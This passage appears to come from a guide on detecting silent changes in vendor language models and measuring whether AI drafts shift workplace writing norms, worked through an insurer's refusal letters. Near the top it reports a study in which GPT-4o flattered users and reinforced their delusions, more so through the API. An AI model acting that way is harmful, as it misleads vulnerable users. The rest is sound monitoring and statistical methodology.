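A model can also behave differently through the API than in the vendor's chat window. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how two ChatGPT models respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat window, even though OpenAI offers that API model for evaluating the chat product. One API endpoint also reversed its behavior between two tests two months apart. Both endpoints in the study were aliases ending in "latest", so a snapshot might have been steadier.

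### One snapshot a year later

Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich tested whether a snapshot still behaved the same after a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, language models played a venture capital investor. They read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same and the founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total. The study measured bias in investment decisions, not workplace norms, but an insurer that relies on an old test of its letters also needs to know whether the model still behaves as it did then.

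Only one of the four models from 2025, OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available by the same route a year later. Facchini sent it the same 5,400 requests, byte for byte, and compared nine effects, such as the premium in funding for founders from elite universities. Taken together, the nine effects had changed (p = 0.005). That premium fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and an advantage for founders with French names disappeared.

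However, no single effect remained statistically significant under the strictest test, which treated the founder name as the unit of analysis and corrected for having nine chances to find a change. The name was the unit because the 5,400 requests used only 36 names, and replies about the same name tend to resemble each other, much like replies to paraphrases of one claim. The result is good evidence that something changed, but only weak evidence of what it was. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the snapshot showed no detectable difference from September 2026, which makes ordinary variation a less likely explanation for the change over the year. The cause remains unknown because outputs alone can't show whether OpenAI changed the weights or something around them, and the 2025 records lack the model name that the API returned.

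All four vendors' newer models had a different pattern of effects from the ones they replaced, though for three of the pairs the two tests were also a year apart. With DeepSeek's newer model, the elite premium among founders who received money fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in how often the model funded elite and other founders grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Someone who tracked only the amounts would have concluded that bias had fallen. An insurer could make the same mistake if it measured only the quality of refusal letters while a new model drafted refusals for more claims.

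The direction of the main bias was much more stable than its size. Founders from elite universities received more in all 16 runs, across five vendors. If the insurer objects to a tendency that all the leading models share, switching vendors may not remove it.

Facchini's five-week repeats also show that a pair of tests is hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, a statistically robust change, while the API returned the same model name. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved, but it had swung by about as much within a single run. With only one repeat per model, Facchini couldn't estimate how much each model normally varies, so he couldn't tell whether Claude's change was real. To recognize unusual behavior, a deployer first needs many measurements from an ordinary period.

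### How much notice vendors give

Retirements are the easiest change to detect because vendors announce them. Facchini compared the notice that vendors promise for generally available models with the notice they gave for the models in the study.

| Company | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
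| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement to compare |
| Together AI, as host of DeepSeek's models | 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown |

In both cases where a comparison was possible, the company gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason for giving less notice for GPT-4.1.

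None of the standard contracts guarantees a stable model or a fixed notice period, and all of them let the vendor change or discontinue the service. Anthropic's 60-day notice period appears in its documentation, which it can edit, but not in its commercial terms. Facchini was the only person who coded these documents, with help from a language model. Negotiated contracts may offer stronger guarantees.

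A model can also become unavailable without being retired. Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from June 12 to July 1, 2026. The insurer should therefore be able to test and adopt a replacement within 60 days. For sudden interruptions, it should also keep a second model that has already passed the test battery.

### Three changes that Anthropic's own tests missed

Vendors can also overlook the effects of their own changes. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in the programming tool Claude Code and two related products.

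| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| March 26 to April 10 | It deleted old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive |
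| April 16 to April 20 | It added a system prompt line that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more | Scores on one coding test fell by 3% |

The word limit was meant to make a new model less wordy. It passed several weeks of internal testing, and the drop appeared only when Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

The first complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so the result looked like a vague general decline. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic to reproduce. Anthropic's staff also often used a different version of the tool from the public one, and the company has since promised that more of them will use the public version.

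The API was unaffected, so a deployer that monitored only the API would have found no change, even though its programmers were using a worse product.

A similar word limit in the insurer's drafting tool would be easy to catch, since its handlers' old letters average 142 words. The idle-session bug would be harder to catch, because every request in the test battery starts a new conversation. The insurer could add a weekly test in which a long conversation pauses for more than an hour and then continues.

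### What a daily log caught in one month

Asking the same questions every day can reveal changes that users would miss. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, sent the same two questionnaires to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days, from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The chatbots had to give scores and short comments. The log revealed three changes in the services:

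- **Claude Sonnet 5** wrote comments about 16% longer on six days. On exactly those days, it also said that its training data ended in August 2026 instead of January. It returned to normal for one day in the middle of this period, then changed again.
- **Mistral's** comments became three to four times longer on September 27, when the company moved the account to a new version of its chat product. The interface showed little more than a renamed option.
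- **Claude Opus 5** gave more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Words such as "uncertain" became about twice as common in its comments, but the comments were no longer than usual.

An insurer that tracked only the length of its letters would therefore have detected two of the three changes. To detect the third, it would also have needed a measure of content, such as the share of letters that explain the policy clause.

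A single unusual day is weak evidence that the vendor changed the model. Sonnet's comments were also long on three other days with no sign of a change, so the evidence came from the cluster of long comments and the different answer about training data. Vasilyev found all three changes by looking back over the data, when patterns are easier to see than on the day itself.

The log also shows why test requests should stay identical. Vasilyev shuffled the order of the questions every day but kept it the same for both runs within a day. All five chatbots' replies differed more between consecutive days than within the same day, most likely because of the shuffling.

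### Tests for any change at all

Ordinary software monitoring counts errors, so it misses changes such as a model starting to write shorter letters. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) therefore recommends tracking the length of outputs and their similarity to earlier ones. Researchers have also developed more sensitive tests that don't require the vendor's cooperation.

**Comparing two sets of replies.** The tester sends the same prompts on two dates and checks whether both sets of replies could have come from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this by comparing the texts character by character or token by token. If replies from different dates differ more than replies from the same date, the model may have changed. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the dates among the replies many times and recalculate the difference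 each time. This needs only the text of the replies, and the researchers provide free software. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that a third of the services it audited deviated from the original weights of Meta's Llama models.

**Tracking token probabilities.** Some APIs report the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" many times, request one token and record the logarithms of these probabilities. They then calculate:

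difference = average over all tokens of |mean log-probability on date 1 − mean log-probability on date 2|

These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing changes, so this test also uses shuffling to estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through the gateway OpenRouter returned the probabilities. Hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers contacted providers, but none confirmed a specific change.

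Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for trigger prompts, where the model's two most likely first tokens are tied. At temperature zero, the least random setting, a model usually gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A small change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model gives only one of them.

The researchers send each of five prompts three times. If an unchanged model gives two answers equally often, all three replies to one prompt will match a quarter of the time. This will happen for all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks (0.25⁵). The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One corresponded to a host's announcement that it had redirected a Mistral model's name to a different model.

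The method found usable prompts on 78% of the endpoints searched. It fails when the API hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. Some models, including Claude Fable 5.1, also don't let customers set the temperature.

The table shows what a year of hourly checks would cost at GPT-4.1's prices. Accuracy is the chance that the test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

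| Method | Access needed | Cost per year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies of 50 tokens | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the API | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Trigger prompts | Text, at temperature zero | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The first two rows come from the 2025 paper and the third from the 2026 paper, which used more models. All of these models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the researchers made the changes themselves, deliberately keeping many of them tiny. Comparing replies works better for large changes than the table suggests.

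Other tests check whether a host or reseller is providing the right model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model to pick from a short list, such as letters or colors, and compares the answers with those from the developer's own API. This works because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048, with a false alarm rate set at about 5%. The test usually detected when one of 16 models replaced another, but a different system prompt or setting can also trigger an alarm. For open-weight models, *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that compares each of the host's replies with about 100 from a copy the buyer runs.

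Lower numerical precision can be harder to detect. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit of a very small model, one kind of question revealed the lower precision in 42% of queries and another in only 6%, barely above the false alarm rate of about 5%.

These tests are too sensitive and too narrow to replace the insurer's own. A single step of fine-tuning can trigger them without noticeably changing any letter. But according to the 2025 paper, a vendor could shorten replies without affecting the first token, and the token-probability test would miss it. They are mainly useful to the insurer as supporting evidence. If one of them raises an alarm on the day the letters change, the vendor is a likely cause.

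### A control chart for the letters

The insurer can monitor its letters with a control chart, which factories use to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment. Suppose its software sends the model the same 20 requests every morning, without the house prompt, and calculates the average length of the letters. Over the first two months, these daily averages have a mean of 110 words and a standard deviation of 4. The usual alarm limits are:

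mean ± 3 × standard deviation = 110 ± 12 = 98 to 122 words

If nothing changes and the daily averages follow a normal distribution, an average will fall outside these limits by chance about once every 370 days. With 20 independent indicators, the insurer would get a false alarm about every 18.5 days (370 ÷ 20), and staff would probably start ignoring the alarms. The insurer could widen these limits to 95 to 125 words, and the other indicators' limits in proportion, to get back to about one false alarm a year, but it would then take longer to notice real changes. It's probably better to set alarms on four or five important indicators and use the others to investigate what happened.

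The false alarm rate depends heavily on the standard deviation. If the true standard deviation is 5 words instead of 4, limits of 98 and 122 will give a false alarm about every 61 days. The insurer therefore needs a long initial period, preferably one that includes weekends and busy hours.

A control chart is slow to reveal small changes because it looks at each day separately. A CUSUM chart, which Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest for token probabilities, adds up changes across days. To detect shorter letters, the insurer starts a total at zero and each day adds 108 minus that day's average. The total resets to zero if it falls below zero, and the insurer investigates if it passes 20. A second total, which follows the same rules but adds each day's average minus 112, detects longer letters. Together they give a false alarm about every 465 days.

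| New true average | Control chart: average days to alarm | CUSUM: average days to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 106 words | 44 | 10 |
| 102 words | 6 | 4 |
| 98 words | 2 | 3 |

The insurer can run both, since one is slightly faster for large changes and the other is much faster for small ones.

A deployer shouldn't run an ordinary significance test every day and act on the first p-value below 0.05. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulation in which checking the accumulating data 100 times in this way produced a false positive in 37.6% of studies.

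If the insurer might end a contract over a change, it needs a stronger guarantee. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a method based on e-values, a measure of evidence that can be checked continuously. After the chart gives an alarm, the insurer starts collecting new data. Each day, it divides the probability of that day's average if the model now writes 106 words by the probability if it still writes 110. It multiplies these ratios together and concludes that the model has changed if the product reaches 20. If the model hasn't changed, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the insurer keeps checking. If the daily average has a standard deviation of 4, a day at 110 words multiplies the product by 0.61 and a day at 106 multiplies it by 1.65, so six days in a row at 106 would be just enough to reach 20.

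### A monitoring routine

The insurer could combine these methods as follows:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every day | Send the 20 fixed requests with and without the house prompt. Save the replies, the settings and the model name that the API returns. Run a token test if the API allows it. |
| Every week | Run the full test battery, including the conflict tasks, the lowest reasoning setting and the long conversation with a pause. |
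| Every month | Read the vendor's changelog and retirement notices. Have the AI judge score a set of old letters again. |
| After any notice of retirement, redirection or a new version | Run the full battery immediately. |

If the old letters' scores change, the judge has changed. Facchini similarly recommends that deployers record their own prompts and scoring rules, so they can tell a change in the measurement from a change in the model.

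Running the requests with and without the house prompt helps to identify the source of a change. If letters get shorter in both runs, the model's default has probably changed. If they get shorter only with the house prompt, the model may be following instructions differently, or someone at the insurer may have edited the prompt.

### What to do after an alarm

The insurer should start with its own system, because a colleague's edit to a prompt is easier to find than a change at the vendor. It can compare the prompt, settings and software with the saved versions, then have the judge rescore yesterday's letters. If nothing has changed, it should resend the 20 requests several times to see whether the difference persists.

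If it does, the insurer should find out which cases changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests a simple measure:

behavioral drift = requests with a different outcome ÷ all requests

For the insurer, the possible outcomes might be a refusal letter, a request for more evidence and a referral to a colleague. Suppose 15% of requests (24 of 160) now have a different outcome, while two runs of the unchanged model usually differ on 8%. Someone should read those 24 replies, because some of the changes may be improvements. If a refusal letter no longer explains the clause, the outcome is still a refusal and this measure can't detect the change, so the insurer also needs its other indicators.

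To find the cause, the deployer should then check the returned model name, the changelog and the results of the token test, compare the drafting tool with the API, and ask the vendor. It may never get an answer. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that new weights, new safety rules, a change in the serving system and ordinary randomness can all look the same from outside. In their trial, a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance could also explain the failure.

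The insurer can often act without knowing the cause. Chishti and colleagues recommend setting minimum standards for each type of risk in advance. If the model falls below one, the deployer can adapt the prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback model, then retest. If only 60% of prompted letters now explain the clause, down from 84%, the insurer might have a second person check every refusal until a revised prompt passes. The insurer should also review the letters it sent between the last normal test and the alarm, since some customers may have received a refusal without a reason.

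If the change is harmless, the insurer can start a new chart around the new average, but it should keep the original one. If the average letter goes from 110 words to 104, and a year later to 98, each drop may be judged harmless, and only the original chart will show the total drop of 12 words.

The charts that track the letters staff send should also show the date of each confirmed change. If the letters became shorter in the same week as the model's drafts, staff are probably passing the change on. The vendor's model is probably not the cause if the letters became shorter over months while the drafts stayed the same.

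## Measuring whether the workplace itself has changed

The monitoring charts can show that letters got shorter while the model stayed the same, but not whether the handlers changed, because most of those letters began as the model's drafts. To find that out, the insurer needs letters that handlers wrote alone and a way to estimate what those letters would look like if nobody had used the model.

Suppose the insurer rolled out the model without its house prompt. The drafts would then average 110 words, 32 fewer than the handlers' old letters.

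### Collecting unaided letters

Once a quarter, every handler could write a refusal letter without AI, using an invented claims file. The first round has to happen before the rollout. All teams should write in the same week, with a fixed, generous time limit, so that a busy month doesn't shorten the letters. The insurer should rotate several files among the teams, because otherwise the effect of a harder file could be mistaken for a change of habit.

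Handlers know someone will study these letters, so they may write more carefully than usual. Letters written during outages are more natural, but there are few of them. If the staged letters average 124 words and the outage letters 115, the change is probably larger than the one measured from the staged letters.

The timing of the sample also matters, because a handler who has read the model's drafts all morning may echo them for an hour without any lasting change in habit. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), a theoretical account of how machine-written phrases can become norms, cites a study in which people adopted a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure. The insurer should therefore collect some letters from handlers who have just returned from vacation. If those letters are back to the old length, the change was mostly short-term imitation.

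### Comparing the same staff over time

The simplest design compares unaided letters before and after the rollout. If they fall from 142 words to 124, the insurer can't attribute the whole 18-word drop to the model, because letters may have been getting shorter anyway.

An interrupted time series allows for this by estimating the trend before the rollout and extending it:

letter length = starting level + trend × month + jump at rollout + change in trend × months since rollout

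The last two terms apply only after the rollout. If letters had already been shrinking by 4 words a year, they would have averaged 138 words after another year, so the model would account for at most 14 words of the fall. This design fails if something else changed at the same time. If a new style guide had arrived in the same month as the model, the estimate of the model's effect would have included the guide's effect. The design also detects sudden jumps better than slow changes, and value drift is usually slow.

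A company with a single team may have no better option. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that experiments on whole teams or offices are so costly that mostly large firms run them, and proposes testing rollout strategies on simulated employees first. Simulation seems a poor way to study drift, because a language model playing a claims handler may already write in the style whose influence the company wants to measure.

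### Comparing early and late teams

With 24 teams, the insurer can give the model to 12 now and the rest a year later. Until then, the later teams show what would have happened without the model. This comparison is called difference-in-differences.

| Words per unaided letter | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early teams | 142 | 124 | −18 |
| Late teams | 140 | 136 | −4 |

estimated effect = −18 − (−4) = −14 words

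share of the gap to the model's default = 14 ÷ (142 − 110) = 44%

Writing alone, handlers in the early teams have moved almost halfway to the model's usual length.

The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rollout. To test this, the insurer can pretend the rollout happened a year earlier and repeat the calculation with older letters. If the assumption holds, the result should be close to zero.

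The insurer should also choose at random which teams start early. In the study of software support agents, managers chose who started first and might have favored weak or strong performers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this using the date when the first person on each agent's team got access, which is less likely to depend on that agent's performance. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 solved problems per hour, but the estimate for chat length hardly changed.

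If teams adopt AI on many different dates, the choice of statistical method matters. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, simulated 5,000 software teams, most of which adopted AI at different times. Because Alenezi knew the true effects, he could check how close each method came to them.

| Method | Estimated rise in the share of software releases that failed |
|---|---|
| True effect | 4.14 percentage points |
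| Before-and-after comparison | 4.53 |
| Two-way fixed effects | 3.82 |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna | 4.33 |

The before-and-after comparison attributed an existing upward trend to AI. Two-way fixed effects, the traditional method for staggered rollouts, partly compares teams that are just starting to use AI with teams that already have it. If the earlier teams are still changing, the method subtracts some of the effect it is meant to measure. The Callaway–Sant'Anna method avoids this by comparing adopters only with teams that don't have the tool yet or never get it. Since value drift probably grows over time, the insurer should use this or a similar method.

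### How much 480 people can show

People on one team share a leader and read each other's letters, so their habits tend to change together. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in people's changes that lies between teams. Suppose it is 0.10:

design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.10 = 2.9

effective sample = 480 ÷ 2.9 = 166

The 480 handlers therefore provide about as much information as 166 unrelated people, or 83 in each group. If the changes in individual handlers' letters have a standard deviation of 30 words, then:

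standard error = 30 × √(1/83 + 1/83) = 4.7 words

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × 4.7 = 13 words

The 95% interval for the 14-word fall runs from about 5 to 23 words, or 15% to 72% of the gap. Even this is slightly too narrow, because there are only 24 teams. An analysis that ignored the grouping into teams would give an interval of 9 to 19 words, which is far too narrow.

Collecting more letters from each handler would help little, and adding teams would help more. Even with unlimited letters and staff on each team, the minimum detectable change would fall only to about 11 words, because the differences between teams would remain.

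In Alenezi's simulation, 12 teams were enough to detect the large effect on how often teams released software, but detecting the rise in failed releases required about 48 teams. Testing whether that rise differed between stronger and weaker teams required almost 400. These figures assume perfect measurement and come from a different kind of work, but they suggest that the insurer shouldn't expect to learn which kinds of teams drift most.

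### Giving teams different versions of the model

Unlike the late teams, the early teams use AI and see this particular model's default. Their letters might have become shorter because the handlers were out of practice, whatever the drafts looked like. To separate the two explanations, the insurer can give every team the same model and randomly assign 12 teams to a system prompt that produces 138-word drafts and 12 to one that produces 110-word drafts.

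Here are two possible results after a year:

| Drafts of 110 words | Drafts of 138 words | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided letters average 124 words | Unaided letters average 136 words | The default affects how staff write |
| Unaided letters average 130 words | Unaided letters average 130 words | AI use in general, or something unrelated to AI |

In the first case, a 28-word difference between the drafts produced a difference 43% as large, or 12 words, between the handlers' letters. Twelve words is just below what 24 teams can reliably detect. The insurer could improve its chances of detecting an effect by using drafts that differ more in length, such as 100 and 150 words. If 43% of the difference again carried over, the handlers' letters would differ by about 21 words.

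Both versions must be acceptable to send to customers. Length is suitable to vary because a refusal letter can explain the clause and the appeal route in either 100 or 150 words. It would be wrong to randomly send some customers letters that hide the reason.

This is the best design for attributing a change to the default, and it still works after every team has the model and no late teams remain for comparison. But it can't measure the effect of using AI compared with not using it, so ideally the insurer would stagger the rollout first and vary the prompts afterward.

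### Whether staff's standards have changed

Shorter unaided letters still don't show what handlers think a good letter is. To measure that, the insurer can have handlers and team leaders from both groups rate the same example letters without knowing who or what wrote them. The set should include old letters that team leaders approved, old ones they sent back, and some of the model's drafts. If raters on the early teams become more lenient toward thin explanations than raters on the late teams, the early teams' standards have probably changed.

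A norm also depends on what people think their colleagues approve of. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) describes a way to measure this. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn money when their rating matches another participant's, so they have a reason to report what they think the group believes instead of their own opinion.

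Burks and Krupka (2011), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Norms and Normative Expectations*, used this method at a large financial services firm. They gave 45 financial advisers and 9 corporate leaders three stories about dilemmas at work. Participants rated the possible responses three times, first trying to match an adviser, then trying to match a leader, and finally giving their own opinion. A quarter of the participants were eligible to be paid $10 per match.

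In one story, an adviser admits to a colleague that he initialed a page for clients who were leaving for vacation. Leaders thought it very inappropriate for the colleague to rebuke him without reporting him, while advisers were more tolerant. Each group predicted the other's view fairly well, so this was a real disagreement. In another story, a client insists on an investment that is too risky. For two of the responses, advisers wrongly believed their leaders shared their view, which points to poor communication.

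The insurer could use example letters instead of stories. It would score the four answers as −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1, as Burks and Krupka did. It would leave out a neutral option because people trying to match each other might all choose it. The invented results below are for a letter that gives its reason in one general sentence.

| Average rating, before → a year later | Early teams | Late teams | Estimated effect |
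|---|---|---|---|
| What a colleague would say | −0.50 → +0.05 | −0.48 → −0.38 | +0.45 |
| Own opinion | −0.52 → −0.40 | −0.50 → −0.43 | +0.05 |

Handlers on the early teams now believe their colleagues accept this letter, though most of them still think it is poor. The workplace norm has weakened because people misjudge one another, so showing them everyone's actual opinions might reverse some of the change. This would be unlikely to work if their own opinions had shifted as much as their beliefs about their colleagues.

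The insurer should also ask handlers to predict a team leader's rating. If handlers wrongly think team leaders accept one-sentence reasons, a clear instruction may be enough. The insurer could separately ask how many of ten colleagues would send the letter, because Krupka and Weber's ratings measure what people think they should do, not what they usually do. It could also have handlers write the fullest explanation they can, which helps distinguish a lost skill from a changed standard.

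The method seems fairly robust. In two online experiments with more than 1,200 participants, König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, found that answers followed the same pattern whether or not the instructions emphasized the paid matching task. But *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms* (2020) warns that people may match on some other obvious feature when they have no clear shared idea of what is appropriate, which could easily happen while a norm is changing. For example, handlers might all give low ratings to letters that look AI-written, so the insurer should format the letters identically and report how widely the ratings vary.

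### Measuring culture through everyday messages

Surveys are occasional, and people don't always answer them accurately. Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Enculturation Trajectories*, instead measured culture at an American technology company from 10.2 million internal emails that 601 employees exchanged over five years. For each month, they compared the style of the emails an employee sent with the style of those the employee received. They counted words in 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swear words, to measure style separately from subject matter.

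The comparison uses a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. For each category, let S be its share of the words counted in sent messages, R its share in received messages, and M the average of S and R:

divergence = ½ × sum of S × log₂(S ÷ M) + ½ × sum of R × log₂(R ÷ M)

The divergence is zero when the messages Maria sends and those she receives use each category of words in the same proportions. Suppose there are only two categories, "I" words and "you" words. If her messages are 80% "I" words and 20% "you" words, and those she receives are 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.035. If hers shift to 70% and 30%, it falls to 0.008.

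New employees began with a noticeably different style from that of their colleagues but reached the company's average level of fit by the end of their first year. Employees with low fit had an estimated 46% chance of being forced out within three years, four times the chance for those with median fit.

These results suggest that a new claims handler will pick up whatever style the team uses, including one that came from a model. They also suggest that people who keep writing in the old style might eventually leave, although the study can't show that style caused anyone to leave.

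The insurer would have to adapt the measure. If everyone sends AI drafts, their messages will look alike even if no one has adapted to anyone else, so the insurer should use messages that staff type themselves, such as short internal chats. It should also compare current messages with old ones, because the measure only compares colleagues with each other, and their fit stays high if the whole company drifts together. Srivastava and colleagues kept the emails on secure servers at the company and deleted the content and names after calculating the scores. Reading internal chats is more intrusive than studying customer letters, and an insurer that already collects letters written without AI may not need the chats.

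### What else could explain the change

When a late team takes over a claim from an early team, it may read the early team's letters and copy the new style. Part of the late teams' 4-word fall could therefore be drift, which would make the estimated effect too small. Suppose the late teams that often take over files from early teams fell by 7 words, while the more isolated ones fell by 1. Using only the isolated teams as the comparison gives an effect of −17 words. The insurer can reduce the problem by putting teams that share many files in the same group.

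**Staff leave and join.** The early teams' average of 124 words might combine an average of 127 among the 80% of handlers who stayed with an average of 112 among newcomers. If those who stayed used to average 142, their average has fallen by 15 words, not 18. The newcomers never wrote the old way, so they haven't changed, even though the workplace has. The insurer should report the two groups separately and compare newcomers on early teams with newcomers on late teams.

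The model can also affect who stays in the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that fewer agents left after getting the assistant, mainly because more of the newer ones stayed. Differences between agents can greatly affect estimates of the assistant's effect. Accounting for these differences and for agents' experience lowered the estimated gain in problems solved per hour from 23.9% to 15.2%.

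**Managers set new targets.** If managers see that drafting is faster and raise the daily quota, letters may get shorter because of the quota rather than the model. Late teams are a fair comparison only if they have the same quota as early teams. Otherwise, the comparison measures the combined effect of the model and the quota. The insurer should keep targets equal across teams during the study and record the date of every change to targets, templates and training.

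**Workload rises.** The extra work after a storm can make everyone write less. It may also increase exposure to the model, since busy people seem to rely on AI more. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an analysis of conference peer reviews that found AI had modified more of the text in reviews submitted close to the deadline. The fixed time limit for unaided letters helps, and the insurer can check whether the effect persists in quiet months.

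**People choose their own tools.** Handlers on late teams may use a chatbot on their phones, while some on early teams ignore the new model. Comparing users with nonusers would be misleading, because people who already prefer short letters may be keener to use AI. The insurer should compare the teams as assigned, then adjust for use, much as Ni and colleagues did at Alibaba. Suppose 80% of letters on early teams and 20% on late teams begin with an AI draft:

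effect of full use = −14 ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = −23 words

This assumes that private tools have a similar default and that late teams don't copy early ones. An anonymous survey can give a rough estimate of private use.

### Linking the change to this model

If the model caused the change, the letters that handlers write without it should become more like the ones it writes by default. Shorter letters are weak evidence of this, because a heavy workload or a new quota would also shorten them. The insurer should look for a feature that the model adds and a busy person would cut. Suppose the model opens every refusal with a sentence of sympathy, which only a third of the old letters did. If handlers' unaided letters get shorter but more of them open with sympathy, time pressure can't easily explain the added sympathy.

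The insurer should list these predictions before it looks at the letters. If several indicators move as predicted, it shouldn't count each one as separate evidence, because shorter letters will usually contain fewer facts and explanations.

A forced change of model provides another test. The vendor decides when to retire a version, so the date is unlikely to depend on the insurer's workload or staffing. Suppose the replacement writes 150-word letters. If the letters staff write unaided get longer over the next six months, after getting shorter for a year, the model's drafts are the most likely reason. If they stay short, the result is harder to interpret, because staff may still be writing short letters out of a habit they picked up from the old model.

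When every team switches on the same day, the insurer has to fall back on an interrupted time series. It can do better by moving teams to the new version in random order while both versions are available. The contract's 30-day overlap is probably too short for habits to change, so an insurer that plans to do this should ask for several months.

### How deep the change goes

A change in the letters staff write unaided may be limited to a few phrases or extend to what staff consider a good reason. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish four levels of change in language and give three signs that a common form has become a norm. The table applies their scheme to the insurer.

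| Level | Possible change at the insurer | Evidence needed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Handlers use the model's favorite words when writing alone | A rise above the old trend and above the late teams | An equal rise on teams without the model |
| Phrases and structure | Different handlers' unaided letters become more alike | Less variation between writers on early teams than on late ones | Similarity only in letters drafted with the model |
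| Framing and arguments | Refusals argue from the policy's wording and no longer from what happened in the kitchen | A shift in the kinds of reasons in unaided letters | A shift that disappears soon after people stop using the model |
| Concepts | "Explaining a refusal" comes to mean citing a clause | Dated changes in guidance and in how staff define the term | Stable definitions despite new wording |
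| Norms | Staff correct letters toward the model's style, expect it from each other, or write it into templates | Team leaders' comments, matching-game ratings and old versions of the style guide | A common style that nobody enforces, expects or writes down |

Changes at the deeper levels matter more but are harder to establish. According to Liapis and Panagopoulos, there is substantial evidence that AI has changed people's choice of words, but none yet that it has changed their concepts, and no systematic evidence that its phrases have become norms. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) similarly cautions that an institution hasn't necessarily adopted a behavior just because people carry it over from their interactions with machines. In the insurer's example, the 14-word fall is only a change in style. The ratings of the one-sentence letter are better evidence that a norm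 has changed.

Word counts can also suggest that drift has reversed when it hasn't. The use of "delve" in research abstracts fell sharply after people learned that it was typical of ChatGPT. Handlers might likewise avoid a few well-known AI phrases while keeping the model's structure and its idea of a sufficient reason.

The insurer should watch templates and training materials especially closely, because a phrase in a template reaches every handler, including those who never use the model. It should save each version with its date and note whether new wording first appeared in a model's draft. If team leaders used to send letters back for more explanation and now send them back to be shortened, they are enforcing a new standard.

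If the model's drafts closely match the old letters, these comparisons won't detect that staff increasingly rely on the model to maintain the standard, because the texts will stay the same. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that only records of where texts came from can reveal this. The insurer can see it in the drafting tool's logs if the share of letters that begin as model drafts rises from 30% to 95% while every indicator stays flat. Its letters would then depend much more on the vendor's next update.

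## Deciding whether a measured change is unwanted

Suppose the insurer has good evidence that its staff's standards have changed. When handlers write refusals on their own, they explain the policy clause less often than before, and they believe their colleagues accept this. Norms also change for good reasons, so this evidence doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. People can agree on what has changed and disagree about whether it matters. *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption* (2024) gives the example of privacy. Some people think surveillance and convenient digital services have made it almost obsolete, while others think the same pressure makes it more precious than ever.

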